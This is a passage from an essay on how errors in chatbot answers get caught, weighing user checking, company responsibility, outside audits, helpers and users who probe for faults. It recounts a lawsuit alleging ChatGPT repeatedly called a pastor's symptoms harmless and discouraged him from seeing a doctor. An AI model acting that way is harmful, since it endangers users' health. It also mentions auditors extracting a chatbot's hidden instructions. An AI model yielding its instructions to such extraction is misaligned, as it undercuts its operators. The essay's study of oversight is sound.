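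Someone else asks a chatbot who killed the Princes in the Tower, the two boys who disappeared from the Tower of London in 1483, and it names Richard III. Historians still disagree, and nobody can confirm the answer unless new evidence turns up. No check can catch an error in the conclusion, so *d* is zero and checking it is never worthwhile, however much is at stake. The user can still check whether the chatbot cited a chronicle that doesn't exist or left out the disagreement among historians.

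This answer matters little to any one reader, but if millions of people read the same one-sided account, it could crowd out the others. The checking rule leaves out that loss because it covers only what each user stands to lose. Similarly, if Frances catches the error about her tablets, she protects herself, but the chatbot may give the next person the same advice.

### Whose job it is

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they rely on people to provide oversight that most evidence suggests they can't provide reliably. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it outperforms people, then ask the same people to catch its mistakes, which is harder than doing the original task. Green argues that such policies make flawed systems seem safe and shift the blame from those who chose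 the system to those who operate it.

After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics it was a "second opinion" that staff would review. A chatbot company does something similar if it advertises expert answers and tells people underneath to check them.

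Green wrote about officials, who have training, colleagues and paid time, none of which chatbot users have. Some users also have more to check than others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that answers are less dependable in places where the training data has gaps, which leaves people there with more checking to do. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have enough power, knowledge and self-control to do it. By that standard, a warning under the chat box can't make Frances responsible for an error she had no way to recognise.

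The best reply to Green's argument is that users have facts no company has. Frances knows what her last blood test showed and what she took this morning, and Leonard has the letter. Even a model that never made a mistake about medicines in general could give Frances a dangerous answer if she didn't mention the ramipril. The company could collect more of this information, but most of the older Americans in AARP's survey were uncomfortable sharing it.

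That reply is right, but it justifies asking much less of users than "check important info" asks. Knowing about her own kidneys doesn't help Frances judge whether 500 mg is the correct starting dose of a drug. It is fair to ask her to mention her other medicines and to read the packet when the chatbot points her to it. The company should be responsible for what the chatbot tells everyone about ibuprofen, and for whether it asks about other medicines before replying. Sterz and colleagues' account allows for this shared responsibility, since two parties can both be responsible for a risk that both could have reduced.

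Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, then win public approval. A chatbot company held to the same standard would need evidence that its customers catch the errors it leaves for them to find. Experiments on general warnings have so far provided little such evidence.

### Reports that get an answer

Reporting an error mostly benefits other people, so a user who followed only the checking rule would never do it. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong deadline to 5,000 people. If one in five notices the error and one in 100 of those people reports it, the company receives ten reports, which is enough to reveal a pattern. One correction would protect everyone who asks afterwards.

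Users who report an answer would gain more if they got a reply telling them whether they were right. A reply would also show them that the report button has an effect. Reports can't replace testing, though, because nobody would have reported Harold's dose.

Users also have a slower option under the law. Article 85 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets anyone who has grounds to think the Act has been broken complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't guarantee a reply, and a chatbot's wrong answer doesn't necessarily break the Act.

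AI companies have sometimes made changes after harm to users led to lawsuits or regulatory inquiries. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) recount that OpenAI refined its models after it was sued by the family of a user who had died by suicide, and then by seven other plaintiffs. OpenAI also set up an eight-person committee on users' mental well-being after an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. The order of events doesn't prove that the lawsuits or the inquiry caused the changes. If they did, it was only after people had been seriously harmed.

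### Audits by outsiders

Independent auditors can estimate how often a chatbot is wrong on a given subject, which no single user can do. They can also find errors like Harold's because they don't depend on users noticing them. But they often have less access to the chatbot than the company does. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) explains that a company's own staff can usually send a chatbot questions automatically, while outsiders may have to type them in by hand. Alternatively, outsiders can try to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions and build a copy to test.

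*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) observes that researchers almost never test the apps and websites through which people talk to chatbots. They usually query the underlying model through a programming interface instead, where it may behave differently. User reports are useful because they come from the version people use.

Audits also go out of date. The health audit that HealthDay reported on appeared in a journal 14 months after the researchers tested the chatbots. People would learn much more about the chatbot they have now from an audit that kept rerunning the same questions, as Full Fact's did.

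### Pharmacists, librarians and family

Under the checking rule, another person can help by raising the chance of catching an error or reducing the effort of checking. A pharmacist does both for Frances, because the pharmacist knows which of her medicines matter and one phone call replaces a search through leaflets. A librarian wouldn't judge the dose but could quickly find the official page, or show the reader of the Richard III answer that historians disagree. An advice worker could help Leonard check his deadline in the same way, if he got an appointment within the month.

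Relatives often know less about the subject but can give a user reason to check the chatbot's answer, though that may not be enough. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* (Yarza Navarro-Schär) describes a lawsuit in which a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. According to the suit, he stayed at home although the people around him urged him to go to hospital, and in July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

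The relative who is best with computers isn't necessarily the best one to ask. Chen, Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Empowerment or disempowerment?*, argue that being able to use AI for health advice doesn't make older people able to judge it, and the same surely goes for a grandson. If he puts Frances's question to the same chatbot, he may get the same wrong answer. Chen, Qian and Zhao also cite research in which looking up health information online could make people more anxious, while having someone else look it up eased their anxiety. People may therefore welcome a relative's help whether or not it is accurate.

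### Users who go looking for faults

Some users test a chatbot before they rely on it. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants held 551 conversations, mostly on subjects close to their everyday use, and could flag any problems they found. They often didn't find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found problems, and those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag any.

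In the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, participants treated their trick questions as a personal audit and took the absence of a glitch as a sign that the chatbot was reliable. Two conversations are far too few to show this, since a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time will often give 20 right answers in a row. Participants also tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with crime, but a chatbot without those faults may still give the wrong dose for a medicine.

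A sceptic who found the chatbot useful may have had good reason to trust it more, so the rise in trust was not necessarily a mistake. Tolsdorf and colleagues measured how trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, not whether they then accepted more wrong answers. The researchers think people relied on surface cues, particularly the chatbot's performance and usefulness. If so, inviting the public to test a chatbot could work as advertising for it.

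People would learn more from testing a chatbot on subjects they already knew. Joan could ask about payroll, where she would recognise a wrong answer, though she would learn little about the chatbot's accuracy on vitamin A. A library or an older people's charity could collect such tests from hundreds of people and have specialists confirm the errors. Two hundred people with 20 questions each would produce 4,000 checked answers, enough to estimate error rates for many of the subjects and give the company a list of specific mistakes to correct.
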